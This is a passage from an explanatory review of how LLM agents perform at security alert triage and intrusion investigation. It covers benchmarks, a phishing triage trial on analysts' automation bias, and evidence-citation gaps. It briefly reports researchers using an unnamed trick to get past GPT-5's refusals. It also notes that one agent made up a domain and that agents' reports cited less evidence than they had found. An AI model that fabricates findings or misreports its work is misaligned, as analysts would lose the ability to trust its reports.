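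The researchers also adjusted AIDA's instructions on 170 other alerts from the same four days, so the instructions may suit this particular attack. To check, they ran AIDA unchanged on a second recorded scenario from the same collection, with 337 alerts, about 6% of them from attacks. This attacker also stole data and cracked passwords. AIDA missed one of the 20 attack alerts and raised two false alarms. For the missed alert, the Strategist searched for a page name that appeared once in a directory enumeration and found only the original alert. The Adversary and the Judge had the same thin evidence and reached the same conclusion, so their reviews could not help much without a better search.

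A simple program can also beat language models on alerts it was not trained on. Rieger, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Possibilities and limitations of using large language models (LLMs) for alert classification*, asked eight language models to sort 178 alerts from a simulated network, 104 of them real threats. The models saw only the alert and could not search. The researchers also trained a simple statistical classifier on some of the alerts and tested it on the rest, repeating this with different splits until it had judged every alert. It missed 10.6% of threats and flagged 13.5% of harmless alerts. GPT-4.5 Preview, the best balanced of the language models, missed fewer threats (6.7%) but flagged 33.8% of harmless alerts. The classifier had the advantage of labelled examples from the same laboratory, which a real SOC may not have. A SOC that does have them should probably test an agent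 against such a classifier before paying for the agent.

### Newer models and other alerts

Tsegai and colleagues ran the five earlier designs only on GPT-4.1. OpenAI released the version used in ALERT-BENCH in April 2025 and has since released several stronger models, so the figure of 40.4% may not hold for current ones.

GPT-4.1 may also be unusually likely to close alerts. In the test by Rieger and colleagues, it missed 31 of the 104 threats and flagged 22 of the 74 harmless alerts. Its predecessor, GPT-4o, missed only 6 threats but flagged 52 harmless alerts. Models given identical instructions can evidently strike very different balances between missed threats and false alarms, so a team that switches models has to measure both again. AIDA's own results also vary by model. On the 300 alerts, the small open model Qwen3.5 9B did as well as GPT-4.1, while the much larger GPT-OSS 120B missed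 21 of the 54 attack alerts.

A stronger model did much better, though on an easier task, in *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, March 2026). The study built a benchmark called SIABench, whose triage part has 135 alerts, 55 of them from attacks. GPT-5 missed 3 of the 55 and raised no false alarms on the 80 harmless alerts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 missed 1 and raised 7 false alarms. GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, missed 8 and raised 34 false alarms.

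In SIABench, however, each alert comes with a file of the relevant network traffic. The agent chooses how to examine the file, but it doesn't have to find the evidence among everything else a company records. For 100 of the alerts, the traffic came from a collection that stores attacks and ordinary activity in separate files. GPT-5's result suggests a good model can recognise an attack when given the right evidence. ALERT-BENCH also tests whether the agent can find that evidence.

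On a separate set of longer investigations, Jajodia and colleagues compared agents that had to reason in writing before each action with agents that simply acted. The reasoning step helped GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet considerably but made no significant difference to GPT-5, which reasons by default. GPT-5 still did better when it received an investigation one question at a time. Newer models may therefore make some parts of a procedure like AIDA unnecessary, but only testing would show which. GPT-5's safeguards also blocked some of the tasks as policy violations until the researchers used a known trick to get around them. A SOC would need a better arrangement, because it couldn't rely on an agent that might refuse to examine an attack.

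Researchers at the University of Oslo and the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment tested how much a fixed workflow helps a model investigate security alerts (Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov, 2026, *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*). They took half an hour of web server logs from during an attack, including 286 failed logins to one account, and half an hour from a quiet period. For both periods, they invented an alert that read only "Suspicious behaviour". Without the workflow, the model received this alert and a summary of event counts. With it, the model chose from prepared searches, had to include a keyword search and could write one search of its own. A second call to the model summarised the results, and a third gave a verdict or requested one more round of searches.

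Without the workflow, four models made 100 attempts each and never called the attack malicious. The study's text describes all of these answers as "benign", but its figures show 264 verdicts of "uncertain" and 136 of "benign". "Uncertain" is a sensible answer to an alert that contains almost no information, and it would leave the case for a person. But Gemma 3 answered "benign" every time, regardless of the input.

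The table shows the verdicts with the workflow, out of 100 runs for each model and period.

| Model | Attack: malicious | Attack: benign | Attack: uncertain | Quiet: malicious | Quiet: benign | Quiet: uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 94 | 0 | 6 | 1 | 89 | 10 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 81 | 4 | 15 | 0 | 52 | 48 |
| GPT-5-mini | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Qwen3 30B | 95 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 85 | 14 |

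This is a large improvement, but the workflow gave the models both a procedure and the logs, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the procedure. GPT-5-mini caught the attack every time but never called the quiet period benign. If used for triage, it would pass every such alert to a person and save no reading. The 400 attack runs all used the same attack, so they show how consistently each model judges that attack but provide little evidence about others.

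Amazon Web Services tested its own agent on a wider range of incidents. In *SIR-Bench*, Begimher, Leo and colleagues (2026) replayed attacks in cloud accounts built for the purpose, producing 794 cases from 129 patterns in the company's incident records. The agent had to search the logs, and it missed 14 of 475 attacks (2.9%) and flagged 85 of 319 harmless cases (26.6%). It caught a larger share of attacks than the 85–90% the researchers give for experienced human analysts, but they attribute that range only to "SOC operational data" and don't say that any analyst worked on these cases. They also built every harmless case so that an investigation would find clear evidence that it was harmless. Real harmless cases often lack such evidence, for example when an administrator doesn't file a change ticket.

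Tests on real alerts look less reassuring. *REFINE* (Chen, Long and Wang, 2026) tested an agent running DeepSeek-V3.2 on alerts from a large company's working SOC, and counted an attack as missed when the agent closed an alert that the company's analysts had escalated. A single missed-attack rate for the whole SOC would have hidden the differences between types of alert. Without company-specific instructions, the agent missed none of the escalated alerts about communication with an attacker's server, 2% of those about phishing, 17% of those about Windows password hashes and 23% of those about suspicious programs.

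The researchers then had a model repeatedly rewrite the agent's instructions, using 100 past alerts of each type, and accepted a version only if the agent missed none of the escalated alerts. If no version had passed, the alerts would have gone to people as before. The researchers then tried the accepted instructions on 150 later alerts of each type. The agent still missed no escalated alerts for three types, but it missed 19% of those about suspicious programs, so a perfect result on past alerts did not guarantee one on later alerts. Because the instructions were cautious, the agent also closed only about a third of the harmless alerts in the later phishing set.

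Analysts' decisions are an imperfect standard for judging an agent, because analysts sometimes close alerts about real attacks and escalate harmless ones. An agent that matched every decision would repeat those mistakes. If an agent correctly disagreed with an analyst, Chen and colleagues would have counted that as an error.

### What an accuracy figure can hide

Chen and colleagues also tried an existing method that rewrites instructions to maximise accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct. On the later alerts about password hashes, accuracy rose from 55% to 87%, but the share of escalated alerts that the agent missed also rose, from 17% to 51%. Analysts had escalated only 19 of those 150 alerts, so the agent could gain more accuracy by closing harmless alerts than it lost by missing escalated ones.

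Vendors nevertheless advertise accuracy. Rapid7's *Helping us help you* (2025) reports that the security company's automatic triage is 99.93% accurate and saves its analysts more than 200 hours a week. The system closes low-risk alerts using machine-learning models trained on the decisions of Rapid7's own analysts, not a language-model agent. The company does not define accuracy, and it gives neither the missed-attack rate nor the share of its alerts that come from attacks.

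If this share is 0.01%, as it was for network alerts at the supercomputing centre, a million alerts would include 100 from attacks. A tool with 99.93% accuracy would make 700 mistakes, which could be of either kind.

| Tool | Attack alerts missed, of 100 | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closes every alert | 100 | 0 | 99.99% |
| Catches every attack | 0 | 700 | 99.93% |
| Catches no attack | 100 | 600 | 99.93% |

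A tool that closes every alert without examining it scores higher than the advertised 99.93%. Two tools could both score 99.93% even if one caught every attack and the other caught none.

This calculation does not show that Rapid7's tool is bad, because Rapid7 handles alerts from many customers, and a far larger share of its alerts may come from attacks than at the supercomputing centre. If the share were 10%, a million alerts would include 100,000 from attacks. Even if all 700 mistakes were missed attacks, the tool would have missed only 0.7% of them. To tell these cases apart, a customer needs to know how many attack alerts the tool received and how many of those it closed. Rapid7 lets customers see why the tool closed a particular alert, which helps someone who already suspects a mistake. To estimate how many mistakes nobody suspects, someone has to check a sample of the closed alerts.

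## Reviewing the tool's work: what the analyst adds

The usual safeguard against an agent that wrongly closes alerts is to have an analyst check its decisions. This check lowers the missed-attack rate only if the analyst notices when the agent is wrong. An analyst who agrees with every verdict catches no mistakes, and overruling verdicts at random does more harm than good because most of them are right.

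People tend to accept a machine's output and discount evidence against it, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. This bias is hard to observe in a working SOC, because when the analyst and the agent agree to close an alert they shouldn't have, nobody notices the mistake. Researchers can instead plant errors in an agent's verdicts and count how many the analysts catch.

### Microsoft's phishing trial

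Microsoft sells an agent that sorts emails employees have reported as possible phishing. It closes the reports it classifies as harmless, so analysts see only the rest. Bono (2025) tested the agent for Microsoft in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, with 167 professional security analysts from outside the company. Each analyst classified 25 emails as malicious or not, using screenshots, the raw text, the links and cleaned copies of the attachments. Analysts could not change their answers, and the fastest and most accurate earned more.

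Bono assigned the analysts at random to three groups:

- The Control group (52 analysts) saw the emails in random order and heard nothing about AI.
- The Aware group (56) saw the emails the agent had flagged at the top of the queue, with the agent's verdict and a short explanation for every email. Bono told them that about 80% of its "malicious" verdicts and 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were right.
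- The Blind group (59) saw the flagged emails at the top too, but without verdicts or any mention of AI.

The emails came from a random sample of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported, 11 of which were malicious. The agent had judged all 93 correctly, so Bono had to create errors for it. For a false clearance, Bono changed the verdict on a malicious email to "not malicious" and attached an explanation that the agent might give for a similar harmless email. Every queue contained five malicious emails, one of them falsely cleared, and 20 harmless ones, one of them falsely flagged. The agent therefore appeared to catch 80% of malicious emails, which Bono describes as close to Microsoft's measurements on large samples.

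Bono calculated that analysts with the agent could find up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute, and attributes 83% of this gain to filtering out harmless emails and 17% to the agent's verdicts and explanations. Only about one reported email in eight was malicious, so an unaided analyst spends most of the day on harmless ones, while an analyst who sees only what a perfect agent flags spends no time on them. Nobody in the trial worked through such a shortened queue, so the calculation uses how the Aware group handled the flagged emails in the full one.

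The figure of 6.5 is also based on an agent that makes no mistakes. If the agent is right as often as the one in the trial appeared to be, the gain is 5.0 times, or 3.1 times if a fifth of the emails are malicious. None of these figures includes the attacks that the agent wrongly marks as safe. An agent that flagged only the most obvious tenth of phishing emails could score just as well, because nearly every email analysts opened would still be an attack.

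### When the agent is wrong

The Aware group judged all 25 emails, including those the real product would have closed. The table compares its answers with those of the Control group, which judged the same kinds of email without seeing any verdict.

| Email and agent's verdict | Analyst's answer | Aware | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious, correctly flagged | Malicious | 88% | 82% |
| Harmless, correctly cleared | Not malicious | 86% | 65% |
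| Harmless, falsely flagged | Malicious | 54% | 48% |
| Malicious, falsely cleared | Not malicious | 46% | 17% |

Analysts who saw a false "not malicious" verdict missed the attack 46% of the time, compared with 17% for analysts without the agent. False "malicious" verdicts on harmless emails had little effect. Analysts without the agent called those emails malicious nearly as often, so the emails probably looked suspicious anyway.

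The Aware group also spent longer than the Control group on each malicious email (about 2.8 minutes, compared with 1.9). It spent less time on each harmless one (1.8 minutes, compared with 2.4), but that difference could be due to chance. The study labels these figures as seconds, but they match the total times only as minutes.

The analysts had good reason to trust the agent. Its verdicts helped them clear many more harmless emails correctly, and they knew that 95% of its clearances were right. The scoring also rewarded agreement. Analysts earned four points for correctly identifying a malicious email and one point for a harmless one. Without other evidence, an analyst would average 0.95 points for calling a cleared email harmless and 0.2 for calling it malicious. In a SOC where a missed attack does far more than four times as much harm as a false alarm, the same analysts might have been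 more suspicious.

### What a review would save

Suppose 100 malicious emails arrive and the agent wrongly clears 20. If nobody reads the cleared emails, all 20 get through. If analysts read them and see the agent's verdicts, they miss 46% of the 20, or about 9. If they read them without seeing the verdicts and do as well as the Control group, they miss 17%, or about 3.

Analysts also wrongly dismiss some of the 80 emails that the agent flags. The next table adds these mistakes, using the trial's rates. The last row doesn't sum exactly because of rounding.

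| Arrangement | Missed of 80 flagged | Missed of 20 cleared | Total missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts read only flagged emails | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Analysts read everything and see all verdicts | 10 | 9 | 19 |
| Analysts read everything but see verdicts only on flagged emails | 10 | 3 | 13 |
| Analysts read everything without an agent | 14 | 3 | 18 |

Analysts who read everything and see all the verdicts miss about as many attacks as analysts without an agent. The agent helps them recognise the attacks it flags, but it also leads them to dismiss some they would otherwise have caught.

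Bono concludes that people should not read the emails the agent clears, arguing that analysts mostly agree with the agent about these emails, so reading them takes a lot of time and adds little protection. But by the trial's figures, analysts who saw the agent's verdicts caught 54% of the false clearances, which in this example is 11 of the 20 attacks.

Bono also reports that the time savings do not reduce protection. With an agent that catches 80% of attacks, analysts who read only the flagged emails would catch 70% overall, against 79% for the Control group. Adjusting for experience shrinks the gap to 4 percentage points, which could be due to chance. However, a trial of this size could easily miss a real loss of a few points, and this one set out partly to test whether recall would stay within about 3 points of the manual rate. With an agent that made no mistakes, analysts would catch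 88%, so skipping the cleared emails makes much more sense if the agent's recall is very high.

The trial gives a better argument for hiding the verdict than for skipping the email. At the trial's natural rate of phishing, 100 malicious emails would arrive with about 750 harmless ones, and the agent would clear 20 of the malicious emails and about 730 of the harmless ones. Reading the cleared emails would take analysts about 22 hours with the verdicts visible and 30 hours without. With the verdicts hidden, they would catch about 6 more attacks but raise about 150 more false alarms, because the Control group wrongly called 35% of such harmless emails malicious and the Aware group only 14%. Whether that is worth it depends on how much harm one phishing email can do. A team that can't spare 30 hours could give analysts a random sample of cleared emails without the verdicts, which would also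 show how often the agent is wrong.

These estimates are rough. Each analyst saw only one falsely cleared email, so the 46% and 17% figures each rest on about 50 decisions. The Aware group always saw that email after the flagged ones, while the Control group could see it at any point, so tiredness may explain part of the gap. The Blind group would be a better comparison because it saw the emails in the same order as the Aware group but without verdicts. However, the study doesn't report the Blind group's miss rate for these emails.

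The invented errors may also make independent review look too effective. The real agent had recognised every falsely cleared email as malicious. The attacks it really misses are probably harder for people to recognise too, so analysts who didn't see the verdict might miss more than 17% of them. Microsoft also has a commercial interest in the result, since it sells the agent and designed the product to close cleared emails without showing them to an analyst. To its credit, it published the figures that count against that design.

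Analysts with less than a year in the job caught 8 to 9 percentage points more of the malicious emails than more experienced analysts did. Bono suspects that this is because junior analysts spend more of their working day on reported phishing. That would fit Kahneman and Klein's view that skill comes from practice at a specific task.

### Editing a draft

Analysts do more than accept or reject verdicts. In *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response*, Kramer, Rosique and colleagues (2025) studied how 18 security analysts at Google worked with a model on the summary that closes an investigation. Managers, auditors and lawyers rely on these summaries. The researchers used 50 real incidents from 2022 and 2023, ten each of cloud intrusions, hidden cryptocurrency mining, exposed passwords or keys, malware and phishing.

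The researchers first had Gemini 1.5 Flash summarize each incident from its investigation ticket, without human help. Fifteen analysts read the tickets and compared these summaries with those people had written at the time. The analysts preferred the human summary in 61% of 211 comparisons and the model's in 39%. They preferred the human summary 79% of the time for malware, but were evenly split for phishing and cryptocurrency mining.

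The analysts' comments show that people and the model made different mistakes. The analysts complained of factual errors in the model's summary in 42% of the comparisons and in the human summary in 4%. One of the model's summaries implied that malware had been blocked before it ran, although its first stage had run. Another reported that a project's owner was improving security, which was not in the ticket. But in 41% of the comparisons the analysts said the model's summary was more complete, often because the human one had left out how the attacker got in or what the team had done about it.

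Analysts then edited 75 of the model's drafts. They reported that 59% needed at least one factual correction. The typical edit changed about a quarter of the text. Editing took 250 seconds on average and writing from scratch took 310, a difference that could be due to chance. Two analysts who had not taken part earlier compared the edited drafts with the original human summaries. They preferred the edited draft in 77% of 150 comparisons and the human summary in 11%, and rated the rest about equal.

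This comparison favours the joint versions because participants wrote them for an experiment, while the originals were written during ordinary work, possibly with other incidents waiting. It would have been fairer to compare the joint versions with the summaries participants wrote from scratch during the experiment, but the study reports no ratings of those. A preference also doesn't show that the editors found every error. Kramer and colleagues warn that tired analysts may let some through, and suggest regularly checking a sample. Gemini 1.5 Flash was a small model even then, and Google has since replaced it several times, so the error rates are probably out of date.

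Still, the study suggests that a person can improve a model's work when the job involves going through it line by line. The editors had the whole ticket and could compare each sentence with the record, whereas an analyst who only has to click "agree" has less reason to look. Seven editors preferred to start from a draft and five from a blank page, and those who disliked drafts mostly complained about having to check the facts. One editor valued writing summaries because "it forces me to zoom out of the details of a case", which helped to confirm that the investigation had answered all its questions. A team that hands over the writing to a model may lose that last check on the investigation.

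### People with less experience

Two experiments from 2025 found that a model's help improved the decisions of people who are not professional analysts, on average. In *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, Tariq, Singh and colleagues (2025) gave 34 people phishing emails and 24 people records of network traffic. Each person judged some examples alone and others while talking to a language model, Llama 2 for the emails and GPT-4 for the traffic.

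| Task | Measure | Model alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | Recall | 100% | 91% | 94% |
| Phishing | Precision | 60% | 73% | 77% |
| Intrusion | Recall | 50% | 59% | 75% |
| Intrusion | Precision | 100% | 73% | 78% |

On the intrusion task, people and the model together found more attacks than either did alone. But each person judged only two traffic records alone and then two with the model's help, so some of the improvement may come from practice.

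Tariq and colleagues also counted how people responded to the advice. In 28 cases, people corrected a wrong answer after the model gave the right one. In 8, they abandoned a right answer for the model's wrong one, and in 14, they kept a wrong answer although the model was right. Following the advice therefore helped more often than it hurt, and people would have done better by following it more often. This was because the models gave a wrong answer in only 9% of the phishing exchanges and 13% of the intrusion exchanges, and often gave no clear answer.

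Pekaric, Zech and Mattson (2025), in *LLMs in Cybersecurity*, compared 11 master's students who worked unaided with 10 who could use any language model. The assisted students did better on routine questions, such as recognising a legitimate email that looked like phishing, but had mixed results on hard ones. The groups are too small to show how large the benefit is.

The assisted students' answers were also more alike. When asked to match four defences to four threats, they all paired spare systems with ransomware, and decoys with long-running targeted attacks. Only 55% of the unaided students chose each of those pairings. This agreement is useful when the model is right. But if a second analyst uses the same model to check the first one's decision, both may make the same mistake, and the SOC would not get an independent second opinion.

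### Deciding before seeing the verdict

The most direct remedy for automation bias is to have the analyst record a decision before seeing the tool's. Researchers call this a cognitive forcing function, a step that interrupts automatic agreement. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, reviews the evidence and reports that committing to a judgement first reduces automation bias more reliably than explanations do, at least in one-off decisions. But in a study of 373 people who judged whether psychiatric patients would become violent, three forcing methods failed to reduce the bias, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

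A milder version shows the verdict but asks the reviewer why it might be wrong. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) cites an experiment in which this reduced over-reliance, but notes that people often found the most effective methods frustrating and cumbersome. Analysts with a long queue would probably start typing the same answer every time. In AIDA, Tsegai and colleagues gave the job of challenging the verdict to a separate model, so it doesn't depend on an analyst's patience.

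None of these experiments tested SOC analysts who decided first and saw the agent's verdict afterwards. The 17% miss rate in the Microsoft trial comes from analysts who never saw a verdict, and seeing one might have led some of them to change a right answer. In the experiment by Tariq and colleagues, people changed a right answer eight times. A SOC could guard against this by saving the analyst's first answer and sending disagreements to another person, so that analysts can't switch to the agent's answer unnoticed.

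An analyst who decides first also has to do the work first, which loses much of the time the agent was supposed to save. Deciding first therefore makes most sense when a decision could do serious harm, and when reviewing samples of closed alerts.

### Showing how sure the tool is

If an agent could tell when it was likely to be wrong, analysts could check only those decisions. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues tested this idea outside security in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026). They collected answers from more than 420 people and from GPT-5-mini to questions on general knowledge, long documents and detecting deception. A program then chose between the human and the AI answer to each question, mostly according to how confident each had been.

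This scored 69.3%, barely better than the 68.9% the model scored alone. People were right where the model was wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, and the model's confidence was little help in identifying those questions because it was often just as high for wrong answers as for right ones.

The researchers then took the questions on which the model was least confident and showed people its two most likely answers, with explanations. Human accuracy rose from 28% to 38%, about the same as the model's. It rose by 17 percentage points on questions where the model was right, but by only 5 points where the model was wrong, a difference that could be due to chance. The participants were members of the public, and analysts working on their own alerts might add more. But the results from Xu and colleagues are a reason to doubt any product that sends only "low-confidence" cases to a person, unless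 the vendor can show that the product's mistakes fall among those cases.

People also take a tool's tone as a sign of its confidence. Tariq and colleagues found that firm wording made people much more likely to follow advice, whether or not it was right. In the phishing task, it raised the odds nearly fivefold. *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences* (Malamas and Koutras, 2026) reports the same effect in a simulated SOC, and also that people who received misleading recommendations early on kept overruling the tool after it had improved. But it gives neither the number of participants nor any statistical tests, so it is weak evidence.

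A larger experiment found no such lasting distrust. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check figures that an AI had supposedly copied from tables in company reports. The first three figures were all correct for some people and all wrong for others, but this made no meaningful difference to how well they checked the next seven. Each person checked only ten tables, and working with the same agent for several weeks might affect an analyst differently.

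One improvement is to calibrate the tool, so that its stated confidence is accurate. When a well-calibrated tool gives alerts a 20% chance of being attacks, about 20% of them are. The analyst still has to decide what to do with such an alert. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, propose that the tool consider how much worse a missed attack is than a false alarm, and recommend escalating any alert above the resulting threshold. If a missed attack is ten times as bad, the threshold is about 9%. The tool would then recommend escalating the 20% alert, which an analyst might close if the interface showed only "80% likely to be harmless".

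Chowdhury and Tanvir found far lower losses with their design, but only in a simulation without analysts. They used a rule that escalates alerts above 70% to represent an analyst misled by raw confidence scores, and a 9% threshold to represent a well-advised analyst. The lower threshold was bound to miss fewer attacks. They published a plan for a study with people, which would have to test whether analysts follow the advice.

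### Making the check cheap

Analysts can miss an agent's mistakes even when it explains its reasoning. The Aware group in the Microsoft trial had an explanation for every verdict and still missed nearly half of the falsely cleared attacks. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes the underlying theory, from Vasconcelos and colleagues, that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit. An explanation doesn't reduce that effort if the analyst has to repeat the investigation to verify it.

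Beck and colleagues found that when people had to type in the right value after marking an AI's figure as wrong, they missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy hardly changed. In a SOC, where missing an attack is usually worse than raising a false alarm, the extra missed errors would matter more than the drop in wrong rejections. If an analyst can confirm a closure with one click but has to write a justification to reopen the alert, the interface probably discourages the corrections that the review is meant to produce.

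A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no difference, though it was only 75 pence. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures.

The kind of error mattered far more. People caught 82% of misspelt figures and 77% of figures copied from the wrong row or column, but only 31% of those that broke the written rules about which figures counted. They could find the first two kinds by looking at the table, but to find the third they had to understand what the figure meant. A SOC analyst might likewise notice a mistyped network address at once but miss that the agent had misread a correct record.

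Banstola and colleagues saw in a working SOC how much easy checks matter to analysts. At first, their agent reported its lookup results as text. These were accurate, but analysts hardly used the agent, and one insisted on repeating every lookup by hand. The researchers then had an ordinary program open each page the agent consulted and attach a screenshot to the report. The language model could only produce text, so it could not have made up the screenshots. Use rose from almost nothing in the first four weeks to 48% of the SOC's tickets in the last four, although the researchers also improved the report's layout in that time.

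Analysts kept at least part of the agent's text on 91% of the 108 tickets the researchers examined, but kept its verdict on only 67%. One analyst asked where an internet domain in a draft had come from and found that the agent had made it up. Nothing in the draft distinguished it from a domain the agent had really looked up.

But nearly all of the analysts' changes made the verdict less serious. They raised only 2 verdicts, both from "uncertain". Judging by the published counts, they accepted all 38 of the agent's "benign" verdicts. Those may all have been right, but the study did not independently check them. It therefore provides no evidence that a review catches attacks the agent has dismissed, the kind of case in which the analysts in Microsoft's trial did worst.

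Screenshots would help least with that kind of mistake, because they only let an analyst confirm what the agent found, and a wrong closure often depends on something it didn't find. ALERT-BENCH's agents closed many attack alerts after searches that returned nothing, and a screenshot of an empty result would look the same whether the search was thorough or badly chosen. To judge such a closure, the analyst needs to see which terms, systems and time window each search covered, and to know what traces an attack would have left there.

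## Investigation: reconstructing an intrusion from incomplete logs

Once an analyst escalates an alert about a real attack, the team has to work out which computers and accounts the intruder used, what they took, and whether they left a way back in. Investigators call this the scope of the intrusion. If the team misses one computer, it may clean up all the others and leave the intruder inside.

### From one lead to the scope of an intrusion

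An investigator starts from one record and looks for a detail that other records share, such as a network address, account name, file name or process identifier (a process is a running program). Searching for that detail turns up more records, which contain new details to search for. Analysts call each of these searches a pivot.

*APTInvestBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces one such investigation by an agent running OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The attack reconstructed a 2019 intrusion by APT27. APT stands for advanced persistent threat, a term for skilled intruders who may stay in a network for months.

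The agent received three unverified leads, one from the attack and two from harmless activity. One lead was a request to a web server. The agent searched for the address that sent it and found a later request for a page called error2.aspx. Pages of this type can contain code that the server runs, so an intruder who adds one may be able to use it to control the server.

The agent then had to find out which program had created error2.aspx. The record of the file's creation gave only the creator's process identifier. A second record, from when that process started, linked the identifier to w3wp.exe, the program that runs websites on Microsoft's web server. Together, the records show that w3wp.exe created error2.aspx, which suggests that the file arrived through the website.

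The agent followed process identifiers and records of which process had started which to two more programs, s.exe and thinprobe.exe. It matched thinprobe.exe's connection to an outside address with a network monitor's record of an encrypted session. It set aside a nearby connection that was only a routine check on a security certificate. In its report, the agent left three matters as hypotheses: how the intruder had exploited the server, whether the web request had caused the file to appear, and what the encrypted session contained.

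The investigation's 22 searches and lookups returned enough evidence to prove all 13 of the attacker's actions, but the report cited enough for only 10. One of the other three was the creation of error2.aspx. The report mentioned the process-start record when describing the program but did not cite it for any finding, so the cited evidence did not identify what created the file.

### Evidence available, found and cited

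APTInvestBench, published in September 2026, measures this kind of gap. The researchers screened 6,217 reports on APT attacks and turned some of them into 56 scenarios, inventing details the reports left out. Software then generated the logs that such attacks would leave, mixed with records of ordinary activity. Of the 16.4 million records, fewer than 0.07% came from the attacks.

For each action by the attacker, the researchers specified which combinations of records would prove it. About 70% of the actions need at least two records. The same rules then give three measures:

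- **Evidence available:** the logs contain a combination that proves the action. The researchers call such an action recoverable.
- **Evidence found:** the agent's searches returned such a combination.
- **Evidence cited:** the report cited such a combination for its findings.

The table applies them to the APT27 investigation and to two investigations of an espionage attack that used a backdoor called Spyder.

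| Investigation | Attacker's actions | Recoverable | Evidence found | Evidence cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APT27, all logs, GPT-6 Astra | 13 | 13 | 13 | 10 |
| Spyder, network logs only, GPT-5.6 Sol | 10 | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| Spyder, all logs, MiniMax-M3 | 10 | 9 | 6 | 1 |

MiniMax-M3 retrieved complete evidence for five actions with a single search for the attacker's domain, but its report failed to support them, so more logs would not have fixed the problem. Counting only the cited actions would make the model look as if it had hardly investigated.

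Because long investigations are expensive, Wang and colleagues tested eleven models on only ten of the 56 attacks. On average, the agents found sufficient evidence for 44.3% of recoverable actions and cited it for 25.0%. Without four older MiniMax models, these averages would be about 57% and 36%. GPT-6 Astra did best, with 75.5% found and 48.2% cited across all the logging conditions. Of every 100 attacker actions, the logs contained enough evidence to prove about 82, GPT-6 Astra found that evidence for 62, and its reports cited it for 39.

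With full logs, the comparison covers 61 recoverable actions in eight attacks. The searches supplied with the leads alone returned enough evidence for 16.4% of these actions. GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model, found evidence for 80.3%, or 49 actions, and cited it for 31. This shows that it can follow an intrusion far beyond its starting point, and its typical investigation took about eight minutes. But the sample is too small to predict how it would do on a different mix of attacks.

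Agents did worse when proving an action required two records instead of one. When one record was enough, they found the evidence 60% of the time and cited it 43% of the time. When they needed two, they found both 28% of the time and cited both 12% of the time. GPT-6 Astra found sufficient evidence but did not cite it in 76 cases. In 61 of these, its report cited none of the records that could have helped prove the action, so most of its omissions did not come from leaving out one record of a pair.

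"Found" here means that a search returned the right records, sometimes only as shortened previews, not that the model necessarily took in what they contained.

The software around the model also affects the citations. The researchers ran MiniMax-M3 in four agent frameworks, the programs that pass a model's searches to the log system and return the results. In three of them, the reports included sufficient citations for 69% to 74% of the actions whose evidence the agent had found. With the fourth, Ref-ReAct, the figure was 89%, but the reports cited about twice as many records per supported action. Many of the extra records were harmless, and a reviewer would have to read them too.

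Wang and colleagues did not test human investigators, so their study doesn't show whether a good analyst would do better than 25% or 48%. People also often fail to give good reasons, as Moosmann's analysts did. The attacks in the study were generated. Every case contained one, so the results don't show how often an agent would report an intrusion when the logs were harmless.

### When the logs change

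Organisations keep different logs. Some computers can't run monitoring software, busy networks may record only a sample of their traffic, and records expire, so a long intrusion can outlast the records of how it began. Wang and colleagues therefore gave agents the same attacks under seven conditions, for a total of 370 cases. The table shows what a perfect investigator could have proved in the ten attacks used for the main tests.

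| Logs the agent could search | Recoverable actions |
|---|---|
| Everything | 97.3% |
| Only records from the computers themselves (endpoint logs) | 85.3% |
| Only records from network sources | 37.3% |
| Only the last four to eight hours, depending on the source | 65.3% |
| Everything, but only about half of the network events | 94.7% |
| Everything except the records that could prove one chosen action | 85.3% |
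| Everything except an equal number of harmless records | 97.3% |

Network logs alone are weak evidence because they record communication between computers but not what the programs on them do. With only these logs, an agent could cite evidence for every action that can be recovered and still document little more than a third of the attack.

To separate the agent's performance from the loss of evidence, the researchers compared only actions that could be recovered from both the full logs and the endpoint logs. There were 41 such actions, giving 451 results across the eleven models. The reports supported 124 of the 451 (27.5%) with full logs and 117 (25.9%) with endpoint logs. Judging by these averages alone, removing the network logs made almost no difference.

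But only 80 of the supported actions were the same. The reports lost support for 44 of the original 124 (35.5%) and gained it for 37 others. The gains nearly offset the losses in the average, but not in an actual investigation, where a team that learns about a new malicious program still needs to know about the stolen account that is no longer in the report. In 32 of the 44 losses, the agent's searches no longer returned sufficient evidence. In the other 12, the searches returned enough evidence, but the report didn't cite it.

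The missing logs probably did not cause all of these losses. Each comparison uses one run per model under each condition, and a language model may investigate the same logs differently a second time. When the researchers removed only harmless records, the reports still lost support for 21 of 81 actions (26%). Repeating the investigations on identical logs would have shown how much of the 35.5% is ordinary inconsistency, but the study doesn't report such repeats. That inconsistency is still a problem for a team relying on one report.

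Most of the losses also came from the weaker models. GPT-6 Astra lost support for 1 of 20 actions and GPT-5.5 for 1 of 17, while MiniMax-M3 lost it for 10 of 19. The five OpenAI models together lost support for 16 of 80 actions, and the other six for 28 of 44. Because the rate varies so much between models, a buyer should test the chosen model on the logs the organisation keeps rather than assume that a third of its findings will change with the logs.

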